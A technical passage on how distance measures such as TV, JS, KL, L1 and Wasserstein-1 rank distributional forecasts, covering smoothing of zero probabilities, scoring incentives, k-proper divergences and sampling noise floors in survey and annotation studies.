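On each survey, they also tested whether the gap between the best forecast and each of the others was significant. TV and JS put the three simulations and the bell-shaped baseline in the same order on all four surveys, apart from a tie for first place on JS in one of them, but the significance tests gave different results for the two measures. On the General Social Survey, the bell-shaped baseline beat the simulation built from survey data, scoring 0.25 against 0.31 on TV and 0.05 against 0.09 on JS. On a survey about politics,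 that simulation beat the baseline, scoring 0.28 against 0.31 on TV and 0.07 against 0.09 on JS. In both cases, only the JS gap was significant.

Rankings differ more when forecasts are scored on whether their most popular answer is the right one. On the General Social Survey, the simulations' most popular answer matched the real one, allowing for statistical ties, on 67% to 77% of questions. The bell-shaped baseline matched on 45%, although it had better TV and JS scores. On Kurniawan and colleagues' random vectors, the correlation between overlap and the share of correct favourites ranged from −0.03 to 0.73, and was below 0.3 in seven of the eight settings.

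The earlier simulator that Łajewska and colleagues rebuilt also missed many favourites. Training improved its TV on 82.5% of the questions, but its favourite was still wrong on 45.9% of those. On 21.4% of all questions, its favourite was wrong even though its TV was below 0.3.

Some of these misses are minor. On one question in their main experiment, real respondents split 53.0%, 46.0% and 1.0%, and simulated ones split 44.9%, 53.8% and 1.3%. TV is 0.08 and JS rounds to 0.00, but the simulated favourite is wrong. An eight-point error can reverse a close race but not a lopsided one. None of the distribution measures reliably detects such a reversal, so someone who will act on the favourite should score it separately.

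### How close the swapped pairs were

The published averages are enough to work out how many pairs change order and how far apart those pairs were on total variation (TV). The counts include the baselines.

| Measures and study | Forecasts compared | Pairs that swap | TV gap in those pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| TV and JS, Hu and colleagues | 8 | 2 of 28 | 0.002 and 0.007 |
| TV and JS, Łajewska and colleagues | 6 on each of 4 surveys | 2 of 60 | 0.002 and about 0.006 |
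| TV and Wasserstein-1, Łajewska and colleagues | 6 on each of 4 surveys | 5 of 60 | about 0.006 to 0.06 |
| TV and Wasserstein-1, Grief-Albert and colleagues, estimation | 8 | 1 of 28 | 0.007 |
| TV and Wasserstein-1, Grief-Albert and colleagues, emulation | 7 | 3 of 21 | 0.003, 0.011 and 0.101 |

In the rows for Łajewska and colleagues, another four or five pairs are too close to call because of rounding.

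All four swaps between TV and JS involve forecasts less than about 0.01 apart on TV. If two systems of this kind differ by 0.05 in average TV, a reader can be fairly confident that they would rank the same way on JS. If they differ by only 0.005, the order on JS could be different, and the gap in TV may also disappear with a new sample of questions.

Close scores are a weaker explanation for the swaps between TV and Wasserstein-1. In the two swaps with the widest TV gaps, 0.06 and 0.101, a uniform forecast scores better than the other forecast on TV but worse on Wasserstein-1. A uniform forecast overlaps with every target, which keeps its TV moderate, but it also puts probability at the far end of the scale from where most people answered, which raises its Wasserstein-1. The choice of measure is therefore more likely to change whether a system beats uniform guessing than how the systems rank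 against each other.

Close scores alone are also unlikely to explain why three-quarters of the teams in LeWiDi changed rank. As long as no forecast gives any label less than half its true share, KL and JS are roughly proportional and could reorder only teams with similar scores. With so many changes in rank, either the teams' scores were extremely close or, more likely, many systems gave almost no probability to a label that some annotators had chosen. Systems have reason to make such forecasts on yes-or-no questions with a handful of annotators, because most confident guesses turn out to be right.

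None of the pair counts includes KL. The only count of KL's effect on a leaderboard comes from LeWiDi. Rizzi and colleagues' worked examples imply that a forecast probability of zero was treated as one in a trillion when scored.

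## Near-zero probabilities and what smoothing does to KL

A forecast that gives zero probability to an answer somebody chose has an infinite KL, however good the rest of it is. *How to Evaluate Behavioral Models* (2023) gives an example that shows why scorers rarely accept this result. 100 participants choose among three actions and split 1, 19 and 80. The forecast (0, 0.2, 0.8) is almost exactly right, while the forecast (0, 1, 0) misplaces 81% of the probability. Both have an infinite KL, so they score the same as each other and worse than a uniform forecast, whose KL is 0.559.

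Smoothing removes the zeros. If the scorer replaces each zero with 10⁻⁶, the good forecast scores 0.08, the bad one scores 10.65, and the uniform forecast falls between them. Any replacement from about 10⁻²⁶ to 0.1 gives the same order, but the choice matters a great deal when the forecasts are closer together, as A, B and C are.

### Where a zero comes from

Forecast C is (0.55, 0.26, 0.19, 0), and the target is (0.50, 0.30, 0.19, 0.01). The zero in C could have several causes, which need different treatment.

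C may believe that the fourth answer is impossible. If a category really is impossible, its target probability is also zero, so it adds nothing to KL, and giving it probability through smoothing only worsens the score. Suppose travellers from one city use 40 of 300 airports equally often, and a forecast matches this exactly. Adding 0.001 to the probability of all 300 airports and rescaling moves a fifth of the probability to unused airports. This raises the forecast's KL from 0 to 0.223, almost nine times A's score in the four-answer example.

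C may also have rounded. Hu and colleagues, for instance, ask assistant models to write their forecasts as percentages, such as "Option A: 30%, Option B: 70%". If a model rounds to whole percentages, 0% could mean anything below 0.5%, so it is reasonable to replace that zero with 0.25% but not with 10⁻¹².

Or C may have counted only a few samples. Even with a perfect model, a forecaster needs 299 draws to have a 95% chance of seeing the 1% answer at least once. Van der Hoeven, Olkhovskaia and van Erven (2025) point out in *Nearly Minimax Discrete Distribution Estimation in Kullback-Leibler Divergence with High Probability* that for any number of draws, some answer could be rare enough for the sample to miss it. Raw frequencies therefore can't guarantee a finite KL.

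The vector looks the same in all of these cases, so a scorer has to know how the forecaster produced it to smooth it sensibly.

### Three formulas and the cost of a miss

The simplest remedy is a floor ε, which raises every smaller probability to ε:

q′ᵢ = max(qᵢ, ε)

The new numbers add up to more than 1, so a careful scorer then divides each of them by their total. Another remedy adds a constant to all K categories and rescales:

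q′ᵢ = (qᵢ + ε) / (1 + Kε)

A scorer can also mix the forecast with a uniform vector, giving the uniform vector a weight of λ:

q′ᵢ = (1 − λ)qᵢ + λ/K

Adding a constant and mixing are the same operation, with λ = Kε/(1 + Kε). A floor differs because it only rescales the larger probabilities.

If the forecast misses an answer with target share p, and smoothing gives that answer a probability of ε, the answer adds p ln(p/ε) to KL, so each tenfold cut in ε adds 2.3p:

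| Share of the missed answer | ε = 10⁻³ | ε = 10⁻⁶ | ε = 10⁻¹² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.023 | 0.092 | 0.230 |
| 10% | 0.461 | 1.151 | 2.533 |
| 30% | 1.711 | 3.783 | 7.928 |

If every probability in a forecast is at least ε, its KL can't exceed ln(1/ε), so published scores can be checked against the smoothing constant. Wang and colleagues reported a mean KL of 16.0 for their worst method, which is possible only if the constant was below about 10⁻⁷. With a constant of 0.001, no method could have scored above 6.9.

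### Forecast C with its zero replaced

On C's other three answers, the KL terms add up to −0.0047. With a floor of ε and no rescaling, its score is

KL = −0.0047 + 0.01 ln(0.01/ε)

A's score is 0.0256 and B's is 0.0209. A floor ε of 0.01 or less doesn't change either score, because both forecasts give every answer at least 1%. C ranks first when ε is above about 0.00077, second down to about 0.00048, and last below that, so replacing its zero with 0.001 puts it first and replacing it with 0.0001 puts it last.

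Rescaling adds ln(1 + ε) to C's score.

| ε | C's KL, no rescaling | C's rank | C's KL, rescaled | C's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.0047 | 1 | 0.0052 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 0.0183 | 1 | 0.0193 | 1 |
| 0.0005 | 0.0252 | 2 | 0.0257 | 3 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0413 | 3 | 0.0414 | 3 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.1334 | 3 | 0.1334 | 3 |
| 10⁻¹² | 0.2255 | 3 | 0.2255 | 3 |

The negative score in the top row is better than a perfect forecast's score of 0. C gets it because its four numbers add up to 1.01, one percentage point more than any other forecast's total. Any floor above 0.0062 gives C a negative score unless its numbers are rescaled. Rescaling also moves C's two thresholds to about 0.00083 and 0.00051. If C's zero came from rounding to whole percentages, the true figure could be anywhere from 0 to 0.005, and C would rank first over five-sixths of that range.

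The smoothing formula matters much less than the size of the constant. Adding 0.001 to every answer and rescaling gives C a KL of 0.0192, compared with 0.0193 for the rescaled floor. The added constant also changes the KL of the other two forecasts, to 0.0263 for A and 0.0211 for B, but the order stays the same.

L1 and JS need no smoothing constant because neither divides by the forecast alone, and adding one makes little difference. As the rescaled floor falls from 0.001 to 10⁻¹², C's L1 goes from 0.099 to 0.100 and its JS from 0.0034 to 0.0048, while its KL grows almost twelvefold.

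### A published score that depends on its floor

Rizzi and colleagues argue against cross-entropy with an example in which the target is (0.9, 0.1) and one forecast is (1, 0). The cross-entropy of that forecast is infinite, but they report 2.7631, compared with 0.4414 for the forecast (0.7, 0.3). Since 2.7631 equals 0.1 × ln(10¹²), the calculation must have used a floor of 10⁻¹². The same floor gives the 8.2893 in another of their examples, where the target is (0.7, 0.3) and the forecast is (1, 0), because 0.3 × ln(10¹²) = 8.2893.

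The floor doesn't change which forecast wins this comparison unless it is above about 0.012, but it does determine the margin. The cross-entropy of (1, 0) is 6.3 times that of (0.7, 0.3) with a floor of 10⁻¹², and only 1.6 times with a floor of 0.001. Much of the penalty therefore comes from a floor that nobody chose with this question in mind. Rizzi and colleagues warn that the method of smoothing has a large effect on the range of cross-entropy scores.

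The same thing seems to have happened in the LeWiDi contest that they rescored. *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (Leonardelli, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2023) reports cross-entropies of 2.715, 8.908, 3.484 and 7.385 on the four datasets for a baseline that gives every text the dataset's most common label with certainty. A forecast of 50% for every text would have scored 0.693 on all of them.

If the contest's floor was also 10⁻¹², each baseline score is 27.6 times the share of annotators' labels to which the baseline gave zero probability. Those shares would be about 10%, 32%, 13% and 27%. With a floor of 0.01, the baseline would have scored roughly 0.46, 1.49, 0.59 and 1.24 and beaten the 50% forecast on two of the four datasets instead of none.

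On the tweets about Brexit, 8 of 25 teams had a cross-entropy worse than 0.693, and one did worse than the baseline. A system can do worse than 0.693 only by giving confident, wrong forecasts on some texts. A floor could change these systems' scores most, so the worst cross-entropy scores on that leaderboard are hard to interpret without knowing the floor.

### How much to add to a count

When a forecast comes from samples, there is a theory of how much to add. Let nᵢ be the number of times answer i appears in n samples. The add-β rule pretends that each answer turned up β more times than it did:

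qᵢ = (nᵢ + β) / (n + Kβ)

Add-β smoothing is the Laplace rule when β = 1 and the Krichevsky-Trofimov rule, from a 1981 paper, when β = ½. *Batch Universal Prediction via Conditional Additive Smoothing* (2026) gives the Bayesian interpretation. The add-β forecast is the one a Bayesian would make after the n samples, starting from a symmetric Dirichlet prior with parameter β, which is a distribution over the simplex. When β = 1, this prior treats every point in the simplex as equally likely.

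Both constants also have guarantees. The Krichevsky-Trofimov rule suits a forecaster who predicts a long series of replies one at a time, updating after each, because in the worst case its total log score is within a fixed amount of the best any method can achieve. If only the next reply matters and there are two categories, the best constant for long series is slightly different, at about 0.509.

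A different rule is best for minimizing the worst-case expected KL of a single forecast made from n samples. According to *Competitive Distribution Estimation* (2015), Braess and Sauer (2004) found that adding ½ to the counts of answers that never appeared, 1 to those that appeared once and ¾ to the rest is optimal for large n. The expected KL is then at most about (K − 1)/(2n). Van der Hoeven and colleagues cite a proof that the Laplace rule's expected KL never exceeds twice that.

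With four answers and 100 samples, these limits are 0.015 and 0.030. B's score is 0.0209, so a perfect model sampled only 100 times might do no better than B. The limit is for the worst-case target, and the expected KL can be lower on other targets.

If C's forecast came from 100 samples, the counts were 55, 26, 19 and 0.

| Rule | Probability of the fourth answer | C's KL |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace (add 1) | 0.0096 | 0.0044 |
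| Krichevsky-Trofimov (add ½) | 0.0049 | 0.0068 |
| Braess and Sauer (add ½, 1 or ¾) | 0.0049 | 0.0067 |

C wins easily under all three rules. A zero in 100 samples is weak evidence that the answer is rare, so the rules replace it with a probability of half a percent or more. If C had the same shares from about 600 samples, it would tie with B under the Krichevsky-Trofimov rule, and with more samples it would lose. It makes sense for the replacement probability to depend on sample size, but a floor of 10⁻¹² would treat a zero from 100 samples and one from a million identically.

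No constant is best for every target. The guarantees concern the worst case, and *Instance-Specific Sharp Convergence Rate of the Add-λ Estimator via Feature Space Decomposition* (2026) notes that the Laplace rule often performs poorly in practice even though its worst case is nearly optimal. *Competitive Distribution Estimation* tested several rules on six kinds of distribution. The Laplace rule did well on distributions drawn uniformly from the simplex, as its prior assumes, and poorly on the others.

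Smoothing can outweigh the samples when there are many categories. With 300 airports and 100 sampled trips, the Laplace rule adds 300 imaginary trips, so the smoothed forecast is 75% uniform. The Krichevsky-Trofimov rule adds 150, which makes it 60% uniform.

The constant also depends on how reliably the forecaster wants to limit KL. According to van der Hoeven and colleagues, Mourtada (2025) showed that for a limit that holds with probability 1 − δ, the forecaster should add the larger of 1 and ln(1/δ)/K. For four answers and a 99.9% guarantee, that is 1.73 instead of 1. By contrast, unsmoothed frequencies already achieve the best possible rate for L1, and for KL with the forecast as the first argument.

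### When the scorer does the smoothing

Forecasters who smooth their own probabilities are making a different forecast, but if the scorer does the smoothing, the scoring rule changes, and forecasters who know this may stop reporting what they believe.

Suppose a scorer raises every probability below a floor ε to ε without rescaling, and a forecaster believes that an answer has probability r. If the forecaster states zero instead and spreads r over the other answers, the expected log score improves by −(1 − r) ln(1 − r), which is about r when r is small. If r is below the floor, nothing offsets this gain, because the answer counts as ε either way. If r is above the floor, stating zero also lowers the expected score by r ln(r/ε). Stating zero therefore improves the expected score overall whenever ln(r/ε) is less than about 1, which means r is less than about 2.7 times the floor.

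With a floor of 0.01, even someone who knows the target exactly can improve their expected log score by reporting zero for the fourth answer. Reporting (0.505, 0.303, 0.192, 0) lowers it from 1.0694 to 1.0594, and lower is better. Rescaling the floored probabilities to sum to 1 largely removes this incentive, because no report can then score better in expectation than a perfect forecast whose probabilities are all at least ε.

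The organizers of the FluSight influenza forecasting contest handled this problem by limiting how bad a log score could be. *Fast and accurate influenza forecasting in the United States with Inferno* gives the rule as max(−10, ln p), where higher scores are better. This amounts to a floor of e⁻¹⁰, about 0.000045, on p. Bracher and colleagues note that the limit makes the score improper.

The possible gain is small, though. A forecaster can gain at most ε by stating zero for a bin, and the weekly forecasts had 131 bins, so the total gain is at most about 0.006 per question. Forecasters could gain far more under the earlier multibin rule.

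The limit had a larger effect on forecasts that were missing or invalid. *Collaborative efforts to forecast seasonal influenza in the United States, 2015–2016* reports that the organizers also gave −10 to every missing forecast and to every forecast whose probabilities added up to less than 0.9 or more than 1.1. They then averaged the scores and took the exponential to get a "skill" between 0 and 1. One missing week out of 25 multiplies a team's skill by 0.67, compared with a perfect forecast for that week. With a limit of −5, the factor would be 0.82, and with −20 it would be 0.45. Four of the 14 models started late that season, so the choice of −10 affected where they finished.

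The tolerance for sums up to 1.1 could matter more than the floor. Unless the organizers rescaled the forecasts they accepted, a team whose probabilities added up to 1.1 would have gained 0.095 on every question.

When the scorer mixes each forecast with a uniform distribution, forecasters can score better by adjusting their reports to cancel the mixing. Suppose the uniform distribution has a weight of 0.04, which turns each probability q into 0.96q + 0.01. A forecaster who knows the target and reports it honestly is scored on (0.490, 0.298, 0.192, 0.020), for a KL of 0.0030. Subtracting 0.01 from each target probability and dividing by 0.96 gives (0.510, 0.302, 0.188, 0), which the mixing turns back into the exact target, for a KL of 0. The best report again assigns zero to an answer that the forecaster expects 1% of people to give.

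Forecasting platforms can avoid these incentives by limiting the probabilities people may enter, rather than changing them afterwards. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* says that forecasts on yes-or-no questions must lie between 0.1% and 99.9%. The log score of an allowed forecast needs no adjustment, and someone who believes an event has a probability of 0.02% does best by entering 0.1%, the nearest allowed value. This limit lowers their score by about 0.0005 nats on average.

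The limit still determines the worst possible score. Metaculus reports a "Baseline" score, which is 0 for a forecast of 50% and 100 for a perfect one. A forecast of 0.1% scores −897 if the event happens. If the lowest allowed forecast were 1%, the worst score would be −564, and with no limit it would be minus infinity.

On questions with a continuous range of answers, Metaculus adds a uniform density of 0.01 to every forecast, which is a form of mixing. On questions with a list of numerical outcomes, each outcome must have a probability of at least 0.01 divided by the number of outcomes. If forecasters see the adjusted forecast before they submit it, the rule only limits what they can enter. Otherwise, they could sharpen their forecasts slightly to compensate, but they would gain almost nothing because the uniform part has so little weight.

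### Smoothing the target as well

Quantification is the task of estimating what share of a set of items belongs to each class, such as the share of tweets about a product that are positive. Researchers in this field have used smoothed KL for years. *SemEval-2016 Task 4* (2019) describes a contest on tweets that scored these estimates by KL after adding 1/(2T) to every share in both the target and the forecast, where T is the number of items in the test set, and rescaling the shares to sum to 1. Sebastiani (2018) follows the same convention in *Evaluation Measures for Quantification*.

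The constant is 1/(2T), or half an item, because the smallest nonzero share a class can have is 1/T. When the shares come from counting T items, adding this constant to each share and rescaling gives exactly the Krichevsky-Trofimov rule.

Smoothing only the target would make matters worse, because any zero in the forecast would then make KL infinite, even in a category where the original target was also zero. Smoothing both vectors, unlike smoothing only the forecast, keeps a perfect forecast's score at exactly 0, but it replaces the observed target with a smoothed one.

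The convention also makes the result depend on the size of the test set. The table shows scores for the same three forecasts against the same shares, with T set to 100 and then 1,000.

| | KL, T = 100 | KL, T = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0217 | 0.0251 |
| B | 0.0202 | 0.0209 |
| C | 0.0115 | 0.0272 |

C ranks first when the 1% answer is one item out of 100 and last when it is ten items out of 1,000. That is defensible, because missing ten items is a clearer mistake than missing one. But not everyone uses this constant. *A Comparative Evaluation of Quantification Methods* (2021) smooths with 10⁻⁸, which would give C about 0.133 regardless of test set size. *QuaPy* (2021), a software library for quantification, lets users set the constant, so two people can run the same function on the same vectors and get different scores.

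Sebastiani objects that the largest possible KL depends on the target, the number of classes and the smoothing constant, so some test samples count for more than others in an average. In one of his examples, 1% of 1,000 items belong to a class, and KL can range from 0 to 7.46. With a constant of 10⁻⁸, the maximum would be about 18.2. He prefers two simpler measures. Absolute error, which is L1 divided by the number of classes, suits applications where an error of a given size matters equally for every class. Relative absolute error divides each class's error by its true share, so the same error counts for more when the class is rare.

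The organizers of a later contest, *LeQua@CLEF2022* (2021), followed this advice. They dropped KL, made relative absolute error the official measure and also reported absolute error.

Replacing KL with relative absolute error doesn't remove the need for a smoothing constant. Relative absolute error divides by the target, so it is undefined when a class is absent from the test sample, and Sebastiani smooths both vectors to avoid this. If nobody belongs to a class and the forecast gives it 1%, the smoothed relative error for that class is 2 with a sample of 100 items and 20 with a sample of 1,000. A zero causes problems for KL when it is in the forecast, and for relative absolute error when it is in the target. Absolute error doesn't divide by either, so it needs no smoothing.

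## What happens when the target is one outcome or a small sample

L1 needs no smoothing constant, but when the target comes from only a few replies, a forecaster who knows the true shares exactly can get a better expected L1 score by reporting different shares. JS has a milder form of this problem, and KL doesn't have it. The problem is largest when the target is a single outcome.

### One outcome

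Suppose the target puts probability 1 on the category that occurred and 0 on the others, and let r be the probability the forecast gave to that category. KL then equals the log score, −ln r. L1 equals 2(1 − r), because the forecast is 1 − r too low on that category and puts a total of 1 − r on the others.

JS takes a little more work. The midpoint m gives the outcome a probability of (1 + r)/2 and gives every other category half its forecast probability. The divergence of the target from the midpoint is therefore ln(2/(1 + r)), and the divergence of the forecast from it is r ln(2r/(1 + r)) + (1 − r) ln 2. Their average is

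JS = ln 2 + ½[r ln r − (1 + r) ln(1 + r)]

All three scores are 0 when r is 1 and get worse as r falls, but at different rates. Those rates determine what a forecaster should report. The table gives the expected scores of a forecaster who believes "yes" has a 70% probability.

| Reported probability of "yes" | KL | L1 | JS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.611 | 0.840 | 0.185 |
| 82% | 0.653 | 0.744 | 0.179 |
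| 100% | infinite | 0.600 | 0.208 |

A forecaster who believes "yes" is 70% likely should report 70% under KL, 100% under L1 and about 82% under JS divergence. Under L1, moving one percentage point from "no" to "yes" improves the score by 0.02 if the answer is "yes" and worsens it by 0.02 if the answer is "no". Since "yes" is more likely, the forecaster should move every point to "yes". Under JS divergence, the best report r satisfies 0.7 ln((1 + r)/r) = 0.3 ln((2 − r)/(1 − r)), which gives r = 0.817. Someone who believes 60% should report 66%, and someone who believes 90% should report 99.8%. The JS distance is worse, because the best report for a belief of 70% is then 100%.

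*How to show a probabilistic model is better* (2015) describes a "naive scoring rule" that pays experts the probability they gave to what happened, and notes that it doesn't reward truthful reports. The L1 distance between a forecast and a single outcome is 2 minus twice that probability, so it creates the same incentive to misreport. Summing squared differences instead of absolute ones removes this incentive, because the result is the Brier score, which is proper.

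In the four-answer example, L1 can score a wrong forecast better than a perfect one. If the outcome is the answer of one respondent drawn from the target (0.50, 0.30, 0.19, 0.01), a perfect forecast has an expected L1 of 1.25, while a forecast that everyone will choose the first answer gets 1.00. Forecast C, which leaves out the fourth answer and overstates the first, also beats the perfect forecast, with 1.22. Forecasts A and B get 1.29 and 1.30.

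An L1 ranking can therefore depend on whether the scorer pools the replies. If a thousand people answer and the scorer averages their separate L1 scores, C beats both the perfect forecast and A. If the scorer instead turns the replies into shares and computes one L1 distance, the perfect forecast will almost certainly win and A will probably come second. KL gives the same ranking either way, because it differs from the average log score only by the entropy of the pooled shares, which is the same for every forecast.

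### Two to ten raters

When several raters answer a yes-or-no question, the target is the observed share of "yes" answers, which varies from sample to sample. L1 is twice the gap between that share and the forecast, so its expected value is smallest when the forecast is the median of the observed share. Expected squared error is smallest when the forecast is the mean, which is the true share.

Suppose five people rate a text and each has a 70% chance of saying "yes". The observed share is at most 0.6 with a probability of 47% and at most 0.8 with a probability of 83%, so its median is 0.8. Reporting 80% gives an expected L1 of 0.334, compared with 0.346 for the true 70%. The best report depends on the number of raters:

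| Raters | Best report under KL or squared error | Under JS | Under L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 82% | 100% |
| 2 | 70% | 76% | 50% |
| 3 | 70% | 74% | 67% |
| 4 | 70% | 73% | 75% |
| 5 | 70% | 72% | 80% |
| 10 | 70% | 71% | 70% |

The JS column approaches 70% smoothly. For a true share p and n raters, the best JS report is too far from 50% by about (p − ½)/(2n). The L1 column jumps around because the best L1 report is the median of the observed share, which is always a share the raters could produce. With two raters, the possible shares are 0%, 50% and 100%, and the median is 50%.

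With five raters, the report with the lowest expected L1 distance is 60% when the true share is between 50% and 69%, 80% when it is between 69% and 87%, and 100% when it is above 87%. Rounding to these values helps most near certainty. If 90% of people would say "yes", reporting 100% gives an expected L1 distance of 0.200, while reporting the true 90% gives 0.236, which is 18% worse.

### Divergences that are proper for samples

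The term for a measure without this flaw is "k-proper", where k is the number of observations in the target. Thorarinsdottir, Gneiting and Gissibl (2013), in *Using proper divergence functions to evaluate climate models*, introduced it because climate scientists compare a model's distribution of, say, yearly maximum temperatures with a limited number of observed years. Let t be the true distribution and p the frequencies in k observations drawn from it. A divergence d is k-proper if, for every t and every forecast q,

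average of d(p, t) ≤ average of d(p, q)

where the averages are over all the samples that t could produce. In other words, no forecast can beat the true distribution on average.

Any divergence that comes from a proper score is k-proper for every k, and the proof is short. Let S(q, i) be the score of forecast q when category i occurs. The divergence from the frequencies is

d(p, q) = Σ pᵢ S(q, i) − Σ pᵢ S(p, i)

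The second sum doesn't contain q, so it can't affect which forecast does best. The expected frequencies equal the true shares, so the expected value of the first sum is Σ tᵢ S(q, i). This is the expected score of q on a single outcome, and because S is proper, it is lowest when q equals t. This holds even if the observations aren't independent, as long as each has the distribution t.

KL passes because it comes from the log score, and the sum of squared differences passes because it comes from the Brier score. For quantities on a scale, the integrated quadratic distance, which is the integral of the squared gap between two cumulative distributions, also passes because it comes from the CRPS. On whole-number ratings, this distance equals the ranked probability score (RPS).

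Thorarinsdottir and colleagues print the KL formula with its arguments reversed. Their definitions put the forecast first and subtract the expected score of the true distribution. For the log score, with true distribution p and forecast q, this gives Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ), but they print Σ qᵢ ln(qᵢ/pᵢ). When the target is a single outcome, the printed formula is infinite for every forecast that gives some probability to more than one category. Their conclusion about KL is correct for the formula that follows from their definitions.

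Wasserstein-1 distance can score a wrong forecast better than the true distribution when the target is one observation or a small sample. Suppose a quantity is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the target is one observation. The true distribution has an expected distance of 1/3 from the observation, because that is the average gap between two random points. A forecast that the value will be exactly ½ has an expected distance of 1/4. In simulations with k observations, a forecast that put equal probability on k evenly spaced points scored better than the true distribution for every k up to 25. The authors conclude that the distance encourages models with too little spread.

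The same thing happens with ratings. Suppose a fifth of customers choose each rating from 1 to 5, and the target is one customer's rating. The true distribution has an expected Wasserstein-1 distance of 1.6, while a forecast that everyone will choose 3 scores better, at 1.2. RPS ranks the true distribution first, with an expected score of 0.8 against 1.2 for the forecast of 3.

Climate scientists also use the Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of the probabilities. If an event has a true probability of 25% and the target is one outcome, the expected Hellinger distance is 0.451 for a forecast of 25%, 0.377 for a forecast of 10% and 0.250 for a forecast of 0%. Lower is better, so the forecast of 0% scores best of the three. In simulations, the forecast of 10% also beat the true 25% with 2, 5, 6 and 10 observations.

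Some improper measures favour too much spread. One is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. For the quantity between 0 and 1, a forecast that puts half the probability at 0 and half at 1 has an expected distance of ½ from one observation, compared with ¾ for the true distribution.

### What a perfect forecast scores

Even under a k-proper measure, a perfect forecast doesn't score 0 against a sample, because the observed shares differ from the true ones by chance. Its expected score is called the noise floor. For KL, it is about (K − 1)/(2n) with K categories and n respondents. For L1, Rennard and Xypolopoulos (2026), in *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities*, give an approximation that, on the full L1 scale, is

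√(2/(πn)) × Σ √(tᵢ(1 − tᵢ))

The approximate floor comes from treating the error in each observed share as normally distributed. With five equally common answers and 100 respondents, it is about 0.02 for KL and 0.16 for L1. The next table adds JS and other sample sizes.

| Respondents | KL | JS | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.105 | 0.03 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 0.020 | 0.005 | 0.16 |
| 1,000 | 0.002 | 0.0005 | 0.05 |

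The KL and JS floors are inversely proportional to the sample size, but the L1 floor is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so halving the L1 floor takes four times as many respondents.

Individual scores vary around these averages. For large samples, 2n times the KL follows a chi-squared distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom. With five answers and 100 respondents, a perfect forecast's KL therefore has a standard deviation of 0.014 and will be worse than 0.047 about one time in twenty. *Concentration Inequalities for the Empirical Distribution of Discrete Distributions* (Mardia, Jiao and colleagues, 2018) cites a proof that the expected KL never exceeds ln(1 + (K − 1)/n), which is 0.039 in this case.

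The noise affects comparisons between forecasts differently under KL and L1. Splitting ln(pᵢ/qᵢ) into ln(pᵢ/tᵢ) + ln(tᵢ/qᵢ) and averaging over samples gives

average KL(p‖q) = average KL(p‖t) + KL(t‖q)

The first term on the right is the floor, and it is the same for every forecast. On average, sampling noise therefore raises every KL score by the same amount and doesn't change the differences between forecasts. Squared distance works the same way, with a floor of Σ tᵢ(1 − tᵢ)/n.

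L1 distance doesn't split like this. The table shows three forecasts of the five equally common ratings, scored against 100 respondents. Forecast D, in the last row, moves ten percentage points from rating 1 to rating 2.

| Forecast | True L1 | Expected L1 | True KL | Expected KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.20, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20) | 0 | 0.160 | 0 | 0.020 |
| (0.18, 0.22, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20) | 0.04 | 0.167 | 0.002 | 0.022 |
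| (0.10, 0.30, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20) | 0.20 | 0.296 | 0.058 | 0.078 |

The second forecast is worse than the first by 0.04 on true L1, but by only about 0.008 on expected L1. Sampling noise hides small errors under L1 because a sample that deviates in the same direction as the forecast makes the forecast look better. For the same reason, subtracting the floor from an L1 score overcorrects. D's expected score minus the floor is 0.136, while its true L1 is 0.20. Rennard and Xypolopoulos, who subtract the floor, acknowledge the overcorrection and use squared distance where they need an exact correction.

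An experiment with 100 annotators per item shows the effect of the KL floor. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, trained models to predict how people divide over whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. One model learned from the full distribution of annotators' labels. Two others learned from the majority label blended with a uniform vector, a technique called label smoothing. Scored against all 100 annotators, the first model had a KL of 0.136 and the better label-smoothed model had 0.177. When Kohli retrained the models on 80 annotators and scored them against the other 20, both scores rose by 0.035, to 0.171 and 0.212, so the gap between them stayed at 0.041. The formula for the floor predicts a rise of 0.04 with three labels.

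### A false finding about rare groups

Noise floors matter most when the scorer compares groups of different sizes. Rennard and Xypolopoulos asked eight language models to predict how groups of Americans, such as Black Republicans, answered questions in 15 waves of a Pew survey. Groups defined by more identity features are smaller, so their observed shares are noisier. To measure this noise, the researchers randomly split each real group in half and computed the TV between the halves.

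| Identity features | TV between two halves of the group | TV between GPT-4o-mini and the group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.079 | 0.212 |
| 2 | 0.120 | 0.238 |
| 3 | 0.147 | 0.269 |

The model's error grows as features are added, but so does the disagreement between two halves of the same group. Much of the apparent decline in accuracy may therefore come from sampling noise in the survey.

Sampling noise also made people with rare combinations of features look harder to simulate than others. Earlier research had predicted that such people, Republican atheists for example, would be the hardest to simulate. The TV for Republican atheists was 0.277, but 0.099 of that was the noise expected from a small group, and the remaining 0.178 was below the average for typical groups. After this correction, rare combinations were no harder to simulate than common ones.

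### People against people

The distance between two sets of human answers gives readers a reference point they can understand without a formula. Thorarinsdottir and colleagues used a similar reference point when they compared 15 climate models with two reconstructions of past temperatures in Europe. For three of the models, the distance to the data was about the same as the distance between the two reconstructions. They describe this as the best performance one could reasonably hope for.

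Kostikova, Pütz and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration*, did the same with annotators who labelled statements by the kind of solidarity or hostility they expressed towards migrants. For statements with at least three annotations, the researchers split the annotators into two random groups ten times, and the average TV between the groups was 0.45. The votes of three language models, treated as a distribution, had a TV of 0.49 from the annotators. Single models, which put all their probability on one label, had TVs of 0.57 to 0.59, and predictions shuffled among the statements had a TV of 0.75.

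The ensemble's TV of 0.49 looks poor on its own but seems almost as good as that of another set of annotators. The human figure is not the best possible score, though, because both sides of the comparison are small samples. Suppose 60% of people would give a statement one label and 40% another. The expected TV between two annotators and two others is 0.36, while a perfect forecast's expected TV from all four is only 0.21. A model could match the human baseline and still have much room to improve. The same is true of the split-half figures for the Pew survey. Rennard and Xypolopoulos note that the TV between two halves is about twice the floor for the full group, since each half has half the people and both are noisy.

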